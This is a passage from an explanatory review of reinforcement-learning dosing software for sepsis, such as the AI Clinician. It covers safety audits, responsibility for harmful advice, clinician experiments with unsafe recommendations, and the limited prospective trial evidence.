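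The percentages correspond to about 30 decisions, so the vasopressor result is roughly seven decisions against one. The pilot study was small, and a dose that three consultants would reject could still be a good one. But the result gives reason not to rely on the four hazards alone, because the software did slightly better than doctors on those and much worse here.

### Who is accountable for a harmful recommendation

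Habli and colleagues considered who is morally responsible, as distinct from legally liable, if a doctor gives a harmful dose that software recommended. Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding a person responsible for a decision. The person must have had control over it, and must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Someone who fails either condition through recklessness or negligence is not excused.

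The doctor makes the final decision on the AI Clinician's advice, and so meets both conditions for that decision. But the doctor does not control how the software reaches a recommendation, and often cannot find out. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which doctors either work out their own answer first, so the software adds little, or accept the advice without checking it, which weakens both their control and their understanding.

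The engineers are not in a much stronger position, because they cannot specify every situation that will arise when the software is used in intensive care. Habli and colleagues concluded that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for responsibility. They argued that assessments of responsibility should include the developers and safety engineers, so that the doctor does not take all the blame.

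Jia and colleagues designed a workflow in which a doctor first records a dose, then sees the software's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. This ensures that an accountable person has formed an independent view, and it lets researchers measure how far the software changes doctors' minds. But the software saves the doctor no time, at least during the trial period.

Habli and colleagues also criticised the usual safety case, the document in which developers argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Developers normally complete it before the system enters use. Doctors may change how they work once they have the software, and treatments and guidelines change too, so Habli and colleagues recommended updating the safety case with evidence from practice.

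### Learning from care that doctors had stopped

Software could also learn the wrong lesson from the dying patients in Festor and colleagues' data. Nanayakkara and colleagues had already suspected that their networks' advice differed from doctors' practice because the data didn't mark when patients moved to comfort care, in which doctors stop vasopressors as a patient gets worse. The problem could be common, because the share of intensive-care deaths that follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranges from 0% to 84% in published studies.

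Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this the palliative confounder. Software that learns from such records might reduce treatment as a patient deteriorates, even though guidelines recommend more. To detect this, they developed "counterfactual clinical audits", in which they alter a patient's measurements and check whether the recommended dose changes as the guidelines imply it should.

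They audited two models trained on MIMIC-III. The first, MedDT, is a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next dose from the sequence of earlier measurements, doses and rewards. It learns mainly by imitating doctors. Ren and Liao designed the second, HCT-RL, to resist the confounder. It doesn't receive the earlier doses, and it learns to estimate the value of treatments as well as to imitate doctors.

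**Irrelevant changes.** The first audit added random noise to creatinine, a blood measurement of kidney function, and left blood pressure and other signs of circulation unchanged. A sound policy's doses should hardly change. Across five training runs, MedDT's doses changed by an average of 0.060 and HCT-RL's by 0.032, in the units of the model's output. The choice of creatinine is debatable because creatinine is part of the SOFA score and a doctor might reasonably give less fluid to a patient with failing kidneys.

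**Rising lactate.** The second audit targets the confounder directly. Ren and Liao set each patient's lactate to 15 levels in turn, from very low to extremely high, holding each level for the whole 24-hour record and leaving everything else unchanged. They averaged the intensity of the recommended treatment at each level, combining fluids and vasopressors into one number. A rank correlation of +1 between lactate and treatment intensity means that treatment increased at every step, and a negative correlation means that it tended to decrease as lactate rose.

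The third audit lowered blood pressure in 10 steps, first on its own and then while also raising heart rate and lactate. The second situation is more urgent because the patient is sicker, so the vasopressor dose should rise more steeply.

| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting doctors' doses (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) | 65.29 | 63.43 |
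| Treatment as lactate rose | Fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Rose by about 10% |
| Rank correlation with lactate | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Extra vasopressor response in sicker patients | Almost none | Clear |

MedDT did better on both standard measures but worse on all three audits. Its low prediction error is unsurprising, because doses often continue from one step to the next and the model received the previous doses as input. The FQE result is more important, because FQE gave a slightly higher value to a model that reduced treatment as lactate rose.

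When Ren and Liao applied both models to MIMIC-IV without retraining, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for the sicker version of the patient than for the version with low blood pressure alone. They did not repeat the lactate audit on MIMIC-IV, and the audit's main results come from a single training run.

The audits show that MedDT behaves strangely, but they do not establish that comfort care is the reason. The lactate audit combines the two treatments, so the 15% fall could have come from fluids rather than vasopressors. A more direct test would remove patients whose notes record a move to comfort care, retrain the model and check whether the fall disappears. Ren and Liao instead inferred the cause from the contrast with HCT-RL, which also differs from MedDT in its inputs, training method and use of value estimates. One component of HCT-RL gives more weight to treatments that are rare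 for a patient's condition. Stopping a vasopressor in severe shock is probably rare, so this component could strengthen the pattern it was meant to suppress.

Changing one measurement at a time also produces implausible patients. A person whose lactate had been extremely high for 24 hours would rarely have the blood pressure, heart rate and blood acidity of someone with normal lactate. A model's training data contain few such patients or none, so its response to them may be a poor guide to how it would treat real patients. The third audit is more realistic because it changes three measurements together.

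Ren and Liao also designed the audits themselves and used them to compare their own model with one that mostly imitates doctors. A model that imitates doctors is the kind most likely to copy their withdrawal of care. The AI Clinician instead chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value, and nobody has yet reported how it would do on these audits.

### How a harmful policy could pass

A rule that gave every septic patient the same low dose of vasopressor and 100 mL of fluid an hour would make none of the four choices that Festor and colleagues classed as unsafe. It would therefore do better on their test than both the doctors and the retrained AI Clinician. It would also never change a dose suddenly. But it would give a vasopressor to every patient, and most patients in MIMIC-III never received one.

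Ren and Liao's audits would catch that rule, because its doses ignore lactate and blood pressure. But the audits check the direction of dose changes, not whether the doses are right. If HCT-RL doubled every dose, its correlation with lactate would still be +1.00, and its extra response in sicker patients would look better.

HCT-RL doesn't receive the patient's earlier doses, an omission that made Lu and colleagues' model overtreat. Including past doses also carries a risk. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examined a policy for the ICU-Sepsis benchmark and found that the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of patient states. The policy may therefore have learned mainly to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

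Gross used model checking, which calculates the exact probability of an outcome instead of estimating it from samples. The policy saved 87.51% of simulated patients, and Gross proved that no policy could save more in that benchmark. This guarantee is much stronger than any a hazard count can give, but it applies only to the simulated patients. Alif and colleagues showed that these patients' responses to most treatments are assumptions.

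None of these tests measures whether patients do better. Festor and colleagues did not compare outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, because a comparison based on records would have had the same problems as off-policy evaluation. A policy that fails a well-chosen test has a specific fault that its developers can investigate, but passing doesn't rule out faults that weren't tested for. Ren and Liao call their audits a necessary safety screen and write that any policy that passes would still need prospective validation before hospitals used it.

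## Experiments with clinicians who see the recommendations

Doctors make the final treatment decision, so a bad recommendation from the AI Clinician harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it. Several teams have tested how doctors respond to such advice, using old patient records or a mannequin in a simulated ward.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

For a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and displayed its advice in an interface called the AI Clinician Explorer. They recruited 24 intensive-care clinicians from one US hospital system: 15 attending physicians, who are the most senior, three doctors in specialist training, and six advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients. For both fluids and vasopressors, they chose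 whether to start or increase treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

The researchers picked patients for whom the software's advice differed from what doctors usually did. Each clinician treated the first patient without advice and saw a written recommendation for the second. For the third, the researchers added a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the software classified the patient. For the fourth, the chart instead compared five possible treatments by their estimated value and by how often doctors had used them.

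Clinicians made the same choice as the software in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they didn't. They made only 24 decisions without the advice, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither chart made clinicians more likely to agree with the software.

The charts did affect clinicians' opinions of the software. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated it 0.83 points higher for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for boosting confidence when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw text alone. Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, though, so growing familiarity may explain part of the increase. The charts also seemed to make the decisions feel harder. One doctor had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, and spent time working out why the chart listed a kidney measurement instead.

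Half of the clinicians negotiated, accepting part of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest. One of them agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added fluid too. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were of their own plan, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The researchers saw no influence in 45 of the 72 decisions with advice and complete adoption in 12.

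Some of the rejections were probably right. One clinician saw a recommendation to start a vasopressor in a patient without low blood pressure, the fault Jeter and colleagues had warned about, and said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Another compared giving 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

Other rejections are harder to judge. One clinician refused to give a vasopressor before fluids because doing so went against their training, but the ARISE FLUIDS trial later found similar survival with either approach. Nobody knew the best treatment for these four patients, so the study can't show how often the clinicians were right.

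### How far advice moves a dose

Counting how often doctors agree with the AI misses smaller changes, such as a doctor giving somewhat more fluid than planned. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 86 intensive-care doctors for exact doses. The team, from Imperial College London, included three of the AI Clinician's developers. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice.

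For some patients, a doctor saw only the medical record. For others, the doctor also saw one of three things: the doses that doctors in MIMIC-III had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses:

| Added information | Average difference in fluid | Average difference in vasopressor |
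|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation | 90 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. A difference of 90 mL an hour would amount to 360 mL over one of the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. Part of this difference is ordinary disagreement between doctors, because the researchers counted increases and decreases alike as positive. The study did not judge whether the new doses were better.

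Doctors' doses also became more varied when the recommendation was higher than usual practice, perhaps because some doctors followed it and others rejected it. Their doses became more alike when the recommendation was lower. A tool meant to make care more consistent could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

Explaining the recommendation did not measurably increase its effect. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Doctors' own ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

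These results are only weak evidence about better explanations. The explanation in this study listed the measurements on which the patient was most typical of their state, and the chart of measurements in the 2023 US study also described how the software had classified the patient. Neither gave a reason for the dose. Ji and colleagues found that one aggressive recommendation was based on six survivors, and a doctor who knew that would have a much better reason to refuse it.

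### Extreme doses on a simulated ward

The Imperial researchers then tested directly whether doctors would stop dangerous recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors examined six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation on a large screen, and then confirmed or changed their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to deliver them.

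The researchers had written all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of a drug. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient who already had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract reports 92%, which also counts cases where the doctor did not stop the dose but asked for a senior or second opinion. The higher figure assumes that the colleague would be available and would reject the advice.

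They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations on a real ward were unsafe and doctors stopped them at the same rates, they would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. After so many unnecessary stops, doctors or their managers might well decide to check the recommendations less often.

Refusing a dangerous dose is also different from being unaffected by it. The researchers measured influence as

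(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

A doctor who planned to give 0.10 µg/kg/min, saw advice to give 0.50 and settled on 0.18 would score 0.2, having moved a fifth of the way to the advised dose. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. On average, vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Some doctors may therefore have rejected an extreme dose and still moved towards it. The doctors who moved furthest tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection.

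In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Nearly all the doctors kept their original decisions, but the nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation they had stopped.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that the doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

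The study was a weak test of whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. In an earlier experiment on antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, five experts had decided which recommendations were correct. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice in that experiment either.

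Doctors catch far fewer of the less obvious errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rates were 80% and 20%. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them.

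### Offering several treatments instead of one

Software could also leave more of the decision to the doctor. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to learn set-valued policies, which offer every treatment that is nearly as good as the best. A doctor can then choose among them using information the software doesn't have, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

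Suppose the software estimates these values for a patient:

| Treatment | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| 500 mL of fluid | 80 |
| 1 litre of fluid | 78 |
| Low-dose vasopressor | 77 |
| No treatment | 65 |

With a margin of 5%, the cut-off is 95% of 80, or 76, so the software offers the first three treatments. A doctor who hears fluid on the patient's lungs could choose the vasopressor.

A sequence of decisions makes this more complicated, because small losses add up. If a doctor gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of 13 steps, the patient could end up with only 51% of the best possible value. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate each treatment's value on the assumption that the doctor will always pick the worst option offered later. The set of treatments for state *s* is

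π(s) = {a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s)},

where V* is the value under the best possible decisions, ζ is the margin, and Q^π is the value of action *a* if the worst offered option follows at every later step.

They trained such a policy on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. On a critical-care doctor's advice, they replaced the AI Clinician's small fluid doses with levels closer to what doctors order, the highest being more than 2 litres. With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment, often neighbouring doses of fluid.

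Sicker patients had fewer options on average. Tang and colleagues suggested that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. The definition of the margin also contributes, because 5% of a value of 80 is 4 points, while 5% of a value of 20 is 1 point.

In some cases, the policy rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues thought these patients might be so ill that their outcomes would be similar with heavy treatment or none. Confounding could produce the same result if the untreated patients in those states were less ill than their records suggest. Either way, a list containing both extremes gives a doctor little guidance.

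A fixed margin also does not reflect how uncertain the estimates are. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every treatment that might plausibly be the best. Suppose the plausible survival rates are 70–80% for treatment A, 66–76% for B and 50–65% for C. A has the highest lower limit, 70%. B stays on the list with A because its upper limit is above 70%, and C drops out because its upper limit is below it. The doctor can tell from a list of more than one treatment that the data do not settle which is best.

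Evaluating the policy then requires an assumption about which option doctors will choose. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues calculate one value for doctors who choose at random from the list and another for doctors who follow past habits. They demonstrate the method on trauma care and fertility treatment. The method still assumes no unmeasured confounding. If the records omit how ill patients were, the software could offer the wrong treatment as the only option.

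### One recommendation or a list in difficult cases

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds and found that doctors most want help with patients who have several conflicting problems. Established guidelines already cover many simpler cases, so advice on those adds less.

In late 2025, a related team tested how AI advice affects treatment decisions in these difficult cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, recruited 228 US critical-care physicians. Their software finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. This method is not RL, but it can also favor a treatment because the patients who received it were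 already more likely to survive.

Overall, the software's policy scored higher than the doctors' on past records, but its advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. These scores are weak evidence because they came from weighted importance sampling, but the results of the experiment with physicians were consistent with them.

Each physician made decisions about four to six complex patients, with advice for all but one. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the software's advice:

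| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than those who were shown which options to avoid. But no form of advice led to a statistically significant improvement over no advice, so the experiment does not establish that the software helped.

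The single recommendation may have prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". When the advice was poor, physicians tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These choices were often top-rated. This resembles the negotiating the researchers saw in 2023.

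Physicians were not good at recognising poor advice. They chose the exact treatment the software recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they didn't, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Warnings could also mislead physicians. When the software wrongly advised against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing one of them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

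The results give little support to the idea that a list of options protects a doctor's judgement. When physicians saw options to consider, their decisions moved towards those options whether they were good or poor, and some physicians found opposing suggestions frustrating. A hospital that used a set-valued RL policy would face the same problem, although the lists in these experiments did not come from one.

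### When a doctor has grounds to refuse

A doctor can stop a bad recommendation only if they have some reason, independent of the software, to think it is wrong. Medical training gives doctors that reason when the dose is extreme, which is why they did fairly well in the simulated ward. Training helps much less when the choice is between 500 mL and 1 litre of fluid, or between starting norepinephrine now and in two hours. Doctors disagree about such decisions, which is why the AI Clinician's developers chose sepsis dosing.

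Software that improves on current care must sometimes recommend what doctors would not have done, and the doctors then have to tell a better treatment from a harmful one. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Doctors who accept only recommendations that fit what they already believe can use the software to correct lapses and settle close decisions, but they can't learn anything new from it. Accepting other recommendations means relying on the software where they are least able to check it.

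Bedside experience is unlikely to solve this. If a policy's doses raised mortality from 20% to 22%, a doctor who treated 100 patients with it would see two extra deaths on average, and chance alone often causes a larger difference. The ARISE FLUIDS trial had 1,000 patients and still could not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Physicians may also have trouble learning from the outcomes they see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that they struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, although its participants only chose whether to give a treatment.

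Doctors have some information that the software lacks. In the 2023 study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want to gather more at the bedside. They could raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart, and see whether the circulation improved, or they could use ultrasound. One clinician said these checks would settle a disagreement with the software over how much fluid to give.

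This is a good argument for keeping a doctor involved, because such checks can reveal errors caused by missing data. They are less useful against a policy whose doses look reasonable at each step but slightly reduce the patient's chance of survival over several days. The checks also take time, and a doctor who has just seen the ultrasound may no longer need the recommendation. Habli and colleagues had made a similar point about doctors who work out their own answer first.

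### What simulated patients leave out

With simulated cases, researchers can give many doctors the same patient, vary the advice and include dangerous doses without harming anyone. These experiments are good evidence that advice changes decisions. They can't show whether patients would live longer, so researchers have to judge the decisions by other standards. The experiment with 228 physicians used experts' ratings, so a treatment that was better than the experts realised would count as a mistake.

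Doctors on a real ward might catch more errors than the doctors in these studies, or fewer. The doctors in the studies could not watch a patient respond over several hours or discuss the case with their usual team, but they also had no other patients to look after and knew that researchers were studying their decisions. Most were volunteers from academic hospitals or from the researchers' own area.

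The simulated ward also differed from a real one in who would notice a strange dose. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. In the experiment, doctors specified the dose itself, and the nurse followed a script. On a real ward, a nurse might question the dose before giving it, or might assume that the doctor had already checked it.

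Unsafe advice was also unusually common, at two recommendations in six. Doctors who expect errors may look harder for them. After months of sensible recommendations, they might check less carefully and miss a rare dangerous one. An experiment with six patients in an hour can't measure that change, so researchers would have to follow doctors using the software on a working ward.

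## Evidence from patients treated prospectively

To learn how patients fare when doctors use the software on a ward, researchers need a prospective study, in which they enrol patients and then record what happens. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline RL from 2016 to 2026 and found that only three had tested a policy in a human trial. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

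Sepsis or septic shock appears in 14 of the 50 titles, and all 14 studies are among the 45. The list leaves out some relevant work, such as Zhang and colleagues' policy for low blood pressure, so the proportions are approximate. The three trials concerned Parkinson's disease, diabetes and incontinence, and none took place in intensive care.

### Three trials outside intensive care

Deep brain stimulation eases the tremor and slow movement of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Approved devices pulse at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as speech problems. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained software to adjust the strength every two seconds and tested it on four patients at monthly clinic visits.

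The software could choose any strength from zero up to the level the patient's clinicians had already set. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes under close supervision. To collect early training data, the researchers let a program pick strengths at random above a minimum.

Between visits, Gao and colleagues retrained the software on each patient's own data and used off-policy evaluation (OPE) to choose which policies to try next. A poor choice would waste a few minutes of a clinic visit, and they would discover it within weeks. Using OPE this way is much less risky than relying on it as the main evidence that a policy saves lives.

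Over about 15 hours of sessions, the learned policies used 20% to 55% less energy than constant stimulation. Most comparisons of tremor, hand speed, patients' ratings and brain activity showed no significant difference. With only four patients and short sessions, the tests could easily have missed a moderate loss of benefit, so the evidence is stronger for the energy saving than for equal control of symptoms.

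Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a program to recommend insulin doses from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. The program learned partly by trying doses on a model of how patients' glucose responds, and partly by imitating doctors, which kept its doses within a normal range. The team evaluated it with weighted importance sampling and a plot of outcomes against distance from the recommended dose, much as the AI Clinician's developers had. But they then carried out three further checks before the trial:

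- Three specialists set reference doses for 40 past patients and compared other doses with them, without knowing whose they were. The software's doses were off by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
- At a hospital that had not supplied training data, specialists preferred the software's plan to the treating doctor's in 64% of cases.
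- The team connected the software to live hospital records, and doctors reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside before deciding whether to use them. At a repeat review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%.

In the trial, 16 patients received doses from the software for up to five days. A doctor reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them, but accepted 90.2%. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time with low glucose barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%. No patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

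Every patient received the software's advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors alone would have done as well. They might have, because the patients' average glucose fell by exactly the amount the researchers had expected from doctors' usual adjustments when calculating how many patients to enrol (2.5 mmol/L, from about 11). The result is still encouraging about the software's safety under supervision.

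Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, built an app for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. It recommends pelvic floor exercises, drinking patterns and times to urinate. The program learned from the bladder diaries of 150 earlier patients, and its rewards were based on how well patients kept to their training, not how much they leaked. Each change had to stay within a preset range, and a clinician reviewed the recommendation when the program's uncertainty was high.

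Sixteen men used the app for three months, and their median number of leaks fell from 7 a day to 4. This trial had no comparison group either. Fan and colleagues note that the condition typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so some of the men would probably have improved anyway. They describe their findings as exploratory.

### What made these treatments easier to test

All three teams could see the effects of a recommendation quickly, keep it within known limits and correct a mistake. Sepsis dosing is harder on each count:

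| Treatment | Time until a useful measurement | Limit on the software | Response to a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation | Seconds | The clinicians' usual setting | Return to that setting |
| Insulin | Hours | A doctor can reject each dose | Give sugar or change the next dose |
| Pelvic floor training | Days | A preset range of changes | Shorten the exercises |
| Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | Minutes for blood pressure, up to 90 days for survival | Doctors disagree about the right range | Change the vasopressor within minutes; excess fluid takes longer to remove |

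The delay before the outcome is known matters most. Blood pressure responds to a vasopressor at once, but the trial of the nitric oxide blocker showed that it is an unreliable guide to survival. A sepsis trial therefore has to count deaths, which are a slow and noisy measure. Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 13 patients and enrolled 16 in case some dropped out. By the same statistical standards, a sepsis trial would need about 16,000 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%.

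Researchers have the most freedom when a bad recommendation does almost no harm. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes the REINFORCE trial, in which RL personalised text messages about taking medication. The worst likely result of a bad choice was an unhelpful message, so the researchers could compare two groups of patients, all of whom had electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. Even so, patients varied more than the researchers had expected, which made the effect harder to measure.

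### The AI Clinician after 2018

When the AI Clinician paper appeared, Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the project, said the next step would be a trial in UK hospitals with real-time data. An ethics committee gave a favourable opinion of a study named XP1 more than three years later, in January 2022. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* entry describes a plan for two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. The software would start in "shadow mode", processing patients' records without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. Later, the researchers would show the recommendations to clinicians to find out whether the tool was acceptable and technically feasible.

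The researchers wrote in their summary for the public that their previous work had shown the tool's "potential to improve patient survival rates". That claim rested on the 2018 estimates, which by then had drawn several years of criticism.

The developers described XP1 again when they registered a follow-up study, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. They said they had shown off-duty intensive-care clinicians batches of patient data with identities disguised, which let them develop a connection to live hospital records and check the software's safety in current UK patients. The registration gives no figures from those checks.

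Shadow mode can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. The software has only the measurements that exist when it makes a recommendation, so it can't benefit from look-ahead bias. Researchers can also see how often a missing laboratory result or a broken data feed leads it to recommend a strange dose. The patients also receive modern care, unlike those in MIMIC-III.

But shadow mode can't show whether the software's recommended doses would help, because every patient still receives what the doctors chose. Researchers could compare patients whose doctors agreed with the software to those whose doctors didn't, but this would repeat the 2018 paper's confounded comparison with newer data.

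Silent testing also raises an ethical problem. If the software appears to detect a danger the doctors have missed, the researchers must decide whether to tell them. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, warns that silent use of AI complicates informed consent and equipoise, the condition in which doctors are genuinely uncertain which option is better. Withholding advice from a dosing policy of unknown quality is easier to justify than withholding a proven alarm, because nobody knows whether following the advice would help.

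XP2 was to go further by running the software in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. The developers planned for 64 participants, doctors and patients combined, and described the study as preparation for a large randomised trial. XP2 would test whether real-time use was feasible, not whether it improved survival.

The entry rules would have avoided some of the faults critics had found. The developers excluded patients who were not receiving full active care and patients with planned surgical admissions, who often receive precautionary antibiotics without having sepsis. Ji and colleagues' heart surgery patient may have been one such case.

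The registration lists XP2 as "not yet enrolling". Another copy of the entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives planned dates of February to June 2023 and was last updated on 28 February 2023, the day the study was due to start. It lists XP2's status as unknown, and Decentrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists the same status for XP1. These entries show that the developers considered a randomised trial possible, but not whether XP2 took place.

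### What trials of fluids and vasopressors can show

Before ARISE FLUIDS, the randomised trials CLASSIC (2022) and CLOVERS (2023) had already tested the broad choice between more fluid and earlier vasopressors by comparing restrictive with more generous fluid treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that contemporary trials support equipoise between liberal and restrictive early strategies. Like ARISE FLUIDS, these trials give no reason to expect that the AI Clinician's general tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor would save many lives.

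The trials provide much less evidence about matching treatment to the patient. Suppose half the patients in a trial have a mortality of 10% with early vasopressors and 20% with more fluid, while the other half have the reverse. Mortality would then be 15% in both treatment groups, and the choice would appear to make no difference. Software could reduce mortality to 10% by choosing the better treatment for each patient, or raise it to 20% by choosing the worse one.

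Supporters of individualised dosing can fairly argue that a neutral trial leaves room for a benefit, but it leaves equal room for harm. A policy may still be unsafe even if each of its recommendations falls between two strategies that did equally well on average.

Data from a finished trial could test the sorting without treating any new patients. For each patient in ARISE FLUIDS, researchers could calculate whether the AI Clinician's initial recommendation would have favoured fluid or a vasopressor. The trial assigned the two strategies at random, so about half of the 1,000 patients would have received the one that matched the recommendation. The researchers could then compare deaths between that half and the rest, adjusting for any imbalance in the random assignment.

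This comparison would avoid the worst problems of OPE. A doctor's impression of the patient could not have influenced the assignment, and about 500 patients would have treatment that matched the software's advice, instead of the 25 that Gottesman and colleagues found. The comparison would probably detect only a mortality difference of about six percentage points or more, but the AI Clinician's original score implied a larger effect than that. The test would cover only the initial choice of strategy, not the doses the software would recommend over the following days.

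### Newer systems and the same gap

More recent studies have improved on the AI Clinician's methods without moving to a trial. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS) (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used RL to study when to start vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels and that doctors often add to norepinephrine. Frost and colleagues report that the study drew on records from four sources, used one-hour time steps and relied on retrospective evaluation.

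Those choices address several objections to the earlier work, and a decision about a single drug is easier for doctors to inspect than a grid of 25 dose combinations. But none of this removes confounding by what doctors notice at the bedside.

VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, appeared in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), its developers trained the system on data from 3,002 adults at a hospital in Seoul and on the preferences of intensive-care doctors. They tested it on data from 283 other adults at that hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

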